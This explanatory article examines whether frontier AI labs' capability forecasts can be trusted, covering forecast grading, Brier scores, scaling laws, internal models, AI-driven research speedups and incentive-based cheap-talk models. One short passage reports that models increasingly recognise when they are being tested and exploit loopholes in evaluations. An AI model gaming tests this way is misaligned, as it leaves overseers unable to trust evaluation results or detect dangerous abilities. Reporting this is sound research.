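# AI labs' private information and the reliability of their public capability forecasts

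## What counts as a capability forecast, and how is one graded?

A capability forecast is a statement that AI systems will be able to do a given thing by a given time. Some of the most closely followed forecasts come from frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There is good reason to listen to staff at these labs because they see evidence about coming systems before anyone else does, but also reason for care, because public expectations affect the labs' finances, recruitment and regulation. Whether their forecasts deserve belief depends partly on their track record, and judging that record takes some background on how labs build a model and what it means for a forecast to come true.

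### From training to release

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that are adjusted during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs refining. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, and they typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web search or a filter against harmful requests. In the last two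 stages, they release the system, then monitor and update it.

During pre-training, a lab's engineers track the loss, a measure of how well the raw model compresses text (lower is better). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be once pre-training ends. "Labs rarely share this kind of data," writes Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published the company's loss curve a month after OpenAI's chief scientist did the same. Loss curves are one example of private evidence, which is what a lab knows about its models, training runs and research that outsiders cannot see.

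Labs also use models in-house, often before releasing them and sometimes without ever doing so. Definitions of this practice, called internal deployment, vary. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term for any deployment of AI systems inside the companies that develop them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts only work that shapes a lab's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or generating training data, but includes models that the public can also use. For example, OpenAI researchers used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Internal deployment makes forecasts harder to grade because an ability can exist inside a company for some time before outsiders can observe it.

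At or near release, the lab normally publishes a system card (also called a model card), which reports the model's tests, abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. It covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, the model's usefulness for AI research, its behaviour under testing and its scores on dozens of benchmarks. The two products share weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that make it perform like an older, weaker model on cyber tasks. Even at launch, then, what the model can do depends on which product is tested. The card opens with a list of corrections from the weeks after publication. In one, Anthropic admits that it described a grading change that was not yet in place for the published scores.

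A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as graduate-level science questions with known answers or real software bugs with tests that a correct repair must pass. Benchmarks let people compare models and follow progress over time. Forecasters like them because they yield a number, but that number can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better on tests before release than in practice, partly because the tests cover narrow tasks and partly because some of the questions have leaked into training data. Benchmarks also become less useful for measuring progress once the best models approach the maximum score.

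### Four kinds of statement

People use the word "prediction" for at least four different things that labs say.

A 70% probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date is a forecast in the full sense. When the date arrives, anyone can compare the probability with the outcome.

A company goal announces what the company intends to do. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. An observer can later check whether that happened. But a start before or after January would reveal little about the company's foresight, since management may simply have changed its mind. A goal can be kept or missed, but it becomes a forecast only when the speaker adds how likely success is.

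Warnings that something "could" happen are the hardest to grade. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google warned in 2025 that its Gemini model could reach a critical level of cyber capability in the "next few months". The warning would look prescient if Gemini reached that level, but it would not be wrong if Gemini didn't, because Google wrote only "could". Readers also disagree about what odds the word implies. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on such words. The most common answer for "could" was 50 in 100, but only 60% of the analysts came within ten points of it, short of the 70% that the survey required for a consensus. "Might" and "possibly" also fell short, while "probably" passed easily. There was no consensus on "next few years" either, which 34% of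 respondents took to mean two to five years, 30% two to four and 19% two to three.

Such loose wording has also caused confusion outside AI. In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". *How likely is "likely"?* (2018) recounts that Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65%, but when he asked the members of its board, they gave figures from 20% to 80%. Kent later argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for a small set of odds words with fixed meanings.

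A warning with a real condition in it ("if we double our computing power, then...") can be graded when it has a probability and a date, but only if the condition is met.

The remaining kind is a claim about a model that already exists. At the launch of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with the model. That claim is already accurate or inaccurate, and checking it requires access to the model and the designers' records. Launch claims and most of a system card are of this kind, and an outsider should ask whether someone else could repeat the measurement.

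### What a gradable forecast needs

A forecast can be graded if it has a defined event, a deadline, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a test fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting platforms, advises question writers to define every term, name the source that will settle the matter, plan for that source disappearing and think through borderline cases. It also borrows a check from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and answer the question definitively. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" would be hard to answer even then, because nobody has settled how to tell such a goal from one that humans supplied. *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence)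 as a typical ambiguous term, yet many forecasts about AI rely on it.

"AI will soon be able to do the work of a software engineer" is an invented example of a familiar kind of claim. A gradable version might read as follows.

> There is a 70% chance that, before January 1, 2029, an AI system on sale to the public will complete at least 160 of 200 programming jobs that an outside testing body has selected and kept secret. Each job took a professional engineer at least eight hours. A job counts as complete if the system gets no human help after the first instruction and its code passes the same tests as the engineer's version. If the testing body no longer exists, a named university department will run the test.

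Each clause removes a way to dispute the result. A calendar date replaces "soon", in line with Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, which asks for absolute dates and a judge other than the question's author. The words "on sale to the public" settle whether an unreleased model inside a lab would count. A lab could reasonably choose to forecast its internal systems instead, but it would then have to let an outsider examine them. Keeping the test questions secret guards against leaks, and the 80% pass mark prevents a dispute over whether one impressive success is enough. The wording still sets no limit on cost or on the number of attempts, and a careful author would add both.

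A precise question can leave out part of what a vague forecast meant. Engineers also talk to customers, argue about priorities and decide what not to build, and a system could pass this test while being poor at all of that. Metaculus recommends approaching a broad theme through several narrow questions. For the decline of the United States as a world power, its examples are the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's place among reserve currencies and the size of the public debt. The forecast about engineers could be handled the same way, with one question on programming jobs, one on how often a project's maintainers accept AI-written changes, and one on hiring. If all of them resolve in its favor, the vague forecast has probably come true as well.

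Lastly, the forecaster has to put the whole thing on record before anyone can know the outcome, a practice called pre-registration.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability between 0 and 1 is never simply right or wrong, so graders assess many forecasts together. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events an 80% chance, about 80 of them happen.

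The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. A forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the mean of these squares, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

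| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

A more confident forecast improves the score slightly if it is right and worsens it greatly if it is wrong. The main reason for squaring the error, though, is that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*. Someone who believes 60% and says 60% expects a score of 0.24; saying 90% to sound decisive raises that to 0.33.

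This was the aim from the start. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could do well under existing grading schemes by "playing the system", and wanted a rule that would never tempt them to state something other than what they thought. (The original formula adds up the squares for rain and for no rain, so its scores are double the modern ones: 0.08 and 1.28 for the forecast of 0.8.)

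Brier also worked through ten real forecasts of rain, on occasions when it rained three times. In modern units, the forecaster scored about 0.095. Saying "30%" every time would have scored worse, at 0.21. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated over the ten occasions, but they wouldn't have distinguished wet days from dry ones. To earn a good record, a forecaster must be calibrated and also depart from the average when the evidence allows.

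A score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, advises against comparing Brier scores across different samples of events. A desert forecaster who gives a 1% chance of rain every day will score close to zero without any skill, and so will someone forecasting AI who mostly answers questions about things that obviously won't happen next month. It is fairer to compare forecasters on the same questions, or to measure their improvement over a simple baseline. For the ten rain forecasts, that improvement is about 55%.

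One miss at 50% is weak evidence against a forecaster. The score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Suppose a critic suspects that the true chance was only 10%. A miss had a 90% chance of happening if the critic is right and a 50% chance if the forecaster is, so it favours the critic by less than two to one. If the forecaster had said 95%, the same miss would favour the critic by 18 to one.

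Judging a forecaster's accuracy takes many forecasts, even if each one is firm. Suppose one forecaster's "70%" events happen 70% of the time and another's happen 60% of the time. Over ten questions, the first would expect seven hits and the second six, but the first will get six or fewer about a third of the time by chance. Over 100 questions, the expected counts are 70 and 60, and the first forecaster will get 60 or fewer only about one time in fifty. A lab head who makes two dated forecasts a year would take 50 years to make 100. The questions should also be fairly independent, because ten forecasts that all depend on the success of one training run provide little more evidence than one.

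The Brier score encourages honesty only in forecasters who care about their score. Unlike a weather forecaster, who has no stake in whether it rains, a frontier lab may have a large stake in whether investors, officials and future employees expect its next model to be astonishing, safe or years away. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this because the lab holds the information they would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told Transformer that in their safety reporting the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Forecasts raise a further problem, because the people with the best evidence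 about what AI will be able to do also gain or lose by what others believe about it.

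## What do labs know that outsiders do not?

Training a large model is slow and costly, so a lab first tries the design on much smaller models and uses the results to predict how the large one will turn out. Once the large model exists, the lab can test and use it before the public sees it. The lab also knows how much computing power it used on the model and has records of how much AI is helping its staff.

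### Predicting a large run from small ones

Engineers make these predictions with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) grows. A common form is

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

where L is the loss and C the compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab spent, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two constants describe the part that compute can remove: a sets its size and b how fast it shrinks.

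To find the three constants, engineers first settle on a recipe, which covers the model's design, the mix of data and the rules for adjusting settings as models get bigger. They use it to train several small models and measure each one's loss on text kept out of the training data. Suppose three runs use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute and end with losses of 2.60, 1.80 and 1.40. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.80 and the second by 0.40, or half as much. If the pattern holds, the next hundredfold increase will lower it by 0.20 and the one after that by 0.10, and the loss will approach 1.00 without reaching it. So c is 1.00, a is 1.60 and b is about 0.15, and a run with a million units should end with a loss of 1.20. Real measurements are noisy, so engineers use more than three runs and fit the curve that passes closest to all the results.

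The best-known public example is GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted this formula to models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's coding skill on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A model solves a problem if its code passes the tests. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rates, with the sign reversed, shrinks roughly as a power of compute, although the pass rates themselves don't follow a simple curve. Engineers could therefore extrapolate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded their predictions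 before training ended. Most predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Performance on some tasks could not be predicted. In one, Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a gamble with a lucky or unlucky outcome and has to judge whether taking it was a good decision at the time. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse on this task, so extrapolation suggested that GPT-4 would do poorly, but it got nearly every answer right.

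Outsiders could not check these predictions beforehand, because OpenAI released them along with the results. It also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, and its charts showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that the method had worked but could not use it to predict the next model's performance.

### Why skill is harder to predict than loss

More than three years later, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, including an unreleased one. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing them showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. The losses also gave outsiders evidence on whether pre-training was running out of room for improvement. Raschka (2026) welcomed this in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as the first such evidence from a closed lab.

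Anthropic answered with its own losses and scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and some of them appear below.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
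| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within a company, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure them on different data. Anthropic's models also split text into more pieces per word, which lowers the loss per piece, according to Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

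Within each company, loss is a poor guide to skill. The three Claude models have the same loss, yet the last scores more than ten points above the first. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but o3 scores 12 points higher. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Kaplan points out that pre-training loss does not depend on that stage. A scaling law for loss would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in this period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

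*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times the earlier rate of about 0.022. The models' measured capabilities did not speed up as much, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on why. Someone inside a lab who sees the loss drop sharply has good reason to expect a stronger model but much less basis for predicting which jobs it will be able to do.

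### The lead from unreleased models

A lab can test a model that already exists instead of predicting what it can do. The size of this advantage depends on how long only the lab has access to the model.

Companies seldom publish when staff first used a model, so outsiders have to estimate it from other dates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions a March 2026 staff survey about working with Claude Mythos Preview. The company published the model's system card in April, but initially gave access only to selected organisations. In June it released Fable 5, a model for general sale with the same pre-training loss. Anthropic's researchers therefore had access to this level of capability at least two months before ordinary customers did.

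OpenAI had the finished GPT-6 Astra for about five months at most before launch. The model's knowledge runs to April 2026, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, and the programmer Simon Willison covered its launch on September 3. The finished model cannot be older than its newest training data. The actual time was probably shorter, since training and refinement took up part of those five months.

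The charts from late 2026 allow a more direct estimate of how far internal models lead released ones. Anthropic's list includes three unreleased models, with AECI scores of 175.8 (August), 181.8 (September) and 186.3 (November). The company's best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, so by early December Anthropic had not released anything as strong as the model it had in September. Its released models had improved from 169.9 in June (Fable 5) to 177.4 in September (Opus 5.5), or 2.5 points a month. At that pace, the November model's lead of 6.9 points equals a little under three months of progress.

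For OpenAI, the only available measure is loss, which in November was 0.732 for its internal model and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best released model. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured, that lead equals a little over two months of progress.

A lead of two or three months helps labs a great deal with short-term forecasts but hardly at all with long-term ones. A lab predicting what AI will do by next spring may be describing a model that its staff already use. For a forecast about 2030, its unreleased models add only slightly newer points to a trend that outsiders can also follow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, shows how. It uses benchmark scores to place models on a common scale, even when they have not all been tested on the same benchmarks, and then extends the trend.

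Learning something a few months earlier can still matter to governments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. Labs see some of that evidence first. They also have this advantage over each other. Anthropic, for example, had no capability score for OpenAI's unreleased November model.

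### Training compute and algorithmic gains

Forecasters outside the labs often start from compute, because chips and power stations are hard to hide. They estimate how many chips a company has, then multiply by the chips' speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of the time that the chips do useful work. For instance, 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 2 × 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time, would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in three months. This estimate assumes that all the chips spent those months on one model, but a lab also needs chips for experiments, for generating training data and for serving customers, and only the lab knows the split.

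In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He explained that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger runs. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McCandlish admitted the disclosure would somewhat weaken the company's competitive position, which is why labs usually keep such figures secret.

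The statement covers "most" models, so it does not settle how much compute the largest ones used. In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one reader replied that Mythos and Fable could still have exceeded 10^26. But the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic did not reach it by leaving out reinforcement learning.

An error in the compute estimate carries over into the forecast. Suppose outsiders believe that an Anthropic model took 10^27 operations when it took 10^26. They will attribute a tenfold gain to extra compute when it came from better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a tenfold cut takes about 15 months, so the outsiders would expect a company limited to 10^26 operations to need that long to match the model,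 although Anthropic would already have built it with that much compute.

### How much AI speeds up the lab's own research

If AI makes researchers faster, the next models arrive sooner, so a lab that can measure this speedup knows something about the pace of future AI progress. Public benchmarks are little help in measuring it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, leaving out tasks such as choosing which ideas to pursue, and that it is unclear how far good scores translate into faster work.

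Anthropic published some of its internal records on June 4, 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was then preparing to go public. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, the figure that drew the most attention. (Elsewhere the article uses 2024 as the baseline.) By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic cautioned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

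Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic considered somewhat too high. People can misjudge this badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6 times. Speed and output are different measures, but the author revised some views after the announcement.

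Another of Anthropic's tests used records that no outsider could have collected. From researchers' sessions with Claude, the company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher went wrong. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

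Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase in code implies for research. Kwa treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version,

output = code^α × other work^(1 − α)

where α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half. If AI does nothing for the other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

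This version assumes that researchers keep spending half of their time on code. They might instead shift towards coding because it has become so productive, or away from it because they have plenty of code and too few ideas. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula, in which σ (sigma) describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The formula gives the following results for an eightfold rise in code.

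| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time spent coding | Rise in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding much faster for the total to reach eight times the old level. A smaller speed-up is enough if code replaces other work well, because researchers then spend more time coding.

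The greater doubt is whether a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2024. In METR's trial, programmers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (uncertainty range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase in lines by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, which the simplest formula converts to 2.1 times as much output. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would lower the figure to 1.6. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

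Even if the figure were 2.5, the lab's research as a whole would speed up by less than that, because experiments also need chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, if researchers got 2.8 times as much done with the same chips, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. That is compatible with the April system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic put the effect of AI well short of a doubling.

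Anthropic could narrow much of this uncertainty from its own records. It could find out how its researchers divide their time, and check a sample of AI-written code to see how much of it anyone needs. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track researchers' time, and suggest that governments confidentially collect more sensitive figures, such as how a lab divides its compute. Anthropic has since published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

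### What labs don't know either

Inside access does not always settle a question. METR examined private evidence on the pace of research at Anthropic and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put the evidence together. OpenAI's loss curves are also open to doubt. The company acknowledges that it measured the losses on a small amount of data, and Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the sudden drop in 2026 may be an artefact of the measurement.

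Tests of finished models have become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a lab can miss a dangerous ability in a model it has studied for months.

Labs can also fail to foresee what a better model will do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity, the measure of loss on OpenAI's chart, falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but Davidmanheim quotes him as answering "I don't know" about what those capabilities will be. OpenAI's internal model was at 0.732 in November 2026, so at the recent pace OpenAI would reach that range in early 2027.

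## How do a lab's incentives affect what its forecasts tell us?

Labs have a stake in what outsiders expect, but a biased forecast is still useful to people who know the bias's direction and rough size. With frontier labs, even the direction is hard to establish, because different audiences reward them for saying different things.

### Who is listening

| Audience | Does the lab gain by seeming ahead or behind? | Does it gain by seeming safe or dangerous? |
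|---|---|---|
| Investors | Ahead, because they pay for future profits | Safe enough to avoid lawsuits and bans, though a hint of danger also suggests power |
| Customers | Ahead with what is on sale; talk of a far better model next month may make them wait | Safe |
| Recruits | Ahead, because ambitious researchers want to work on the best models | Mixed: some will only join a lab that treats the dangers as real |
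| Regulators | Behind, if strong models bring strict rules; ahead, if the government wants a national champion | Safe, though warnings about AI in general can help a lab if the resulting rules weigh more on smaller competitors |
| Rivals | Ahead, if that discourages them; behind, if they would otherwise race harder | Dangerous, if the warning makes them slow down |
| The public | Ahead on medicine, behind on replacing workers | Safe |

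The strength of each incentive depends on the lab's position. A start-up about to raise money has more reason to impress investors than Google, which can pay for AI research from its advertising income.

An interview with a chief executive reaches all six audiences at once. A forecast that AI will do most office work within two years suggests a huge market to investors and lost salaries to office workers. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% worried about AI taking jobs. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The question was about decisions rather than forecasts, but companies with so little public trust have an obvious reason to sound careful in public.

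Labs also have mixed incentives when they make safety disclosures. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers have an incentive to disclose how they use models internally if they want to assure policymakers that they are managing serious risks. But a lab that reports a dangerous ability to look responsible also tells investors that it has built something powerful.

Because a lab speaks to so many audiences, a critic can find a selfish motive for any statement it makes. The critic can call an early date a pitch to investors, a late date a way to calm regulators, and a warning a boast. Since the critic could have explained the opposite statement just as easily, finding a motive doesn't settle whether the statement is true. It is more useful to ask how much more likely the lab would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false.

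### How far to move

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI systems will be able to do a certain job by the end of next year. A lab then announces that they will. You believe the lab would announce this with probability 0.9 if it were true and, because investors like to hear it, with probability 0.6 if it were false.

In 100 such situations, the claim is true in 20, and the lab says "soon" in 18 of those. The claim is false in the other 80, and the lab says "soon" in 48 of those. The lab is therefore right in 18 of the 66 cases where it says "soon", so its announcement should raise your estimate from 20% to only 27%. A more careful lab, which says "soon" in just 10% of the false cases, or 8 of them, would be right in 18 of 26, so its announcement should raise your estimate to 69%.

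The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, is 1.5 for the eager lab and 9 for the careful one. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so 1 to 4 becomes 1.5 to 4 for the eager lab and 9 to 4 for the careful one.

The eager lab is more informative when it doesn't say "soon" than when it does. It stays quiet in two of the 20 true cases and 32 of the 80 false ones, so its silence should lower your estimate from 20% to about 6%. For the same reason, a lab that gains by sounding optimistic deserves more attention when it pushes a date back than when it brings one forward.

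Agreement between labs is weaker evidence than it seems. If five eager labs said "soon" and each had reached its view independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 7.6, enough to raise a probability of 20% to 65%. But the labs seek money from the same investors, read the same research and hire each other's staff. If all five would say "soon" whenever one did, five announcements would be no stronger evidence than one, and the probability would rise only to 27%.

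The 0.9 and the 0.6 have to be estimated. A lab's record helps, although most labs have made few forecasts that anyone can grade. Economic theory also helps, by showing when a speaker's interests are compatible with telling the truth.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and listeners can't check it when they hear it. A lab's remarks about what AI will do in 2030 are close to cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such talk can convey when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things, in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

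In the simplest version, which Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, sets out for accounting students, a manager knows how good the firm's prospects are and a shareholder decides how much to invest. Replace the manager with a lab that knows how capable its next model will be. Call this *m*, a number from 0 to 1. The investor considers every value equally likely and, after hearing the lab, chooses an investment *y*. The two have these losses:

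investor's loss = (*y* − *m*)²

lab's loss = (*y* − *m* − *b*)²

The investor wants the investment to match the truth, but the lab wants it to be higher by an amount *b*. The investor knows this bias.

A lab can't credibly report an exact figure. If the investor believed every figure, a lab with *m* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.05 would report 0.55. The investor would start subtracting 0.05, the lab would add more to compensate, and soon the investor could learn nothing from the figures. The lab can credibly report a range, however, and an investor who knows only that *m* lies in that range will invest the midpoint.

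For this to hold up, a lab exactly on the border between two ranges must not care which one it names. Otherwise labs just below the border would also claim the higher range. A lab at the border *a* wants an investment of *a* + *b*, so that figure must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. If the lower range has length *L* and the upper one has length *U*, the midpoints are *a* − *L*/2 and *a* + *U*/2, and the point halfway between them is *a* + (*U* − *L*)/4. Setting this equal to *a* + *b* gives *U* − *L* = 4*b*, so each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

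With *b* = 1/20, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges fill the line from 0 to 1 if the shortest is about 0.13 long. Four ranges won't fit, because the upper three alone would take up more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

| What the lab says | What the investor can infer | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| "Modest" | *m* is between 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Good" | *m* is between 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
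| "Extraordinary" | *m* is between 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

The highest claim is also the vaguest, covering more than half of all the possibilities. The lecturer in a 2025 course on MIT OpenCourseWare explains that the width of the top range keeps the speaker honest. A lab with *m* = 0.40 would like an investment of 0.45. Calling its model "extraordinary" would bring 0.73, which overshoots by more than "good" falls short, so it says "good". (A lab may not want unlimited investment because it would have to buy chips it couldn't use and later face disappointed shareholders.)

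As the bias *b* grows, the lab can credibly distinguish fewer ranges. With two ranges, the lower one has length 1/2 − 2*b*, which reaches zero at *b* = 1/4, and from that point the lab can convey nothing. Communication can also fail at any level of bias. If investors ignore everything a lab says, it has no reason to choose its words carefully, and investors are then right to ignore it.

Still, forecasts from a slightly biased lab can carry a good deal of information. By Jiang's formula for the average squared error, the three vague claims in the table cut the investor's typical error from 0.29 to 0.13. The vagueness also hurts the lab, whose average loss is about 0.018 but would be 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting *m* exactly. A mildly biased lab would therefore gain from an arrangement that let investors check its forecasts.

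Claims about risk are usually biased in the opposite direction, so "our models pose little danger" is the phrase that covers the most possibilities. But a vague phrase doesn't prove bias, and Pachocki may have used "further transformative capabilities" simply because he didn't know what they would be.

These results depend on the lab wanting only somewhat more than the truth would justify. A lab that wanted the highest possible share price next month would make the same claim however good or bad its next model was, so investors could learn nothing from it. Investors are also seldom sure how biased a lab is. Jiang describes work by Morgan and Stocken (2003) on stock analysts, some of whom want to help investors while others want to push up prices. Bad news from an analyst can then be credible, but good news can't be fully credible, much as the eager lab's silence in the example above was more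 informative than its announcement.

### One statement, two audiences

A second audience can make a speaker more honest. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a speaker who knows which of two things is true and addresses two listeners, separately or together. One of their examples is a company that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is rich and its trade union to think it is poor. Both may be able to believe what the company says publicly, even though neither should believe what it says in private.

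The same can happen when a lab wants investors to think its next model is strong and regulators to think it is weak. The invented figures below show how much the lab gains if an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| Next model | Gain with investors | Gain with regulators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Weak | −2 | +3 | +1 |

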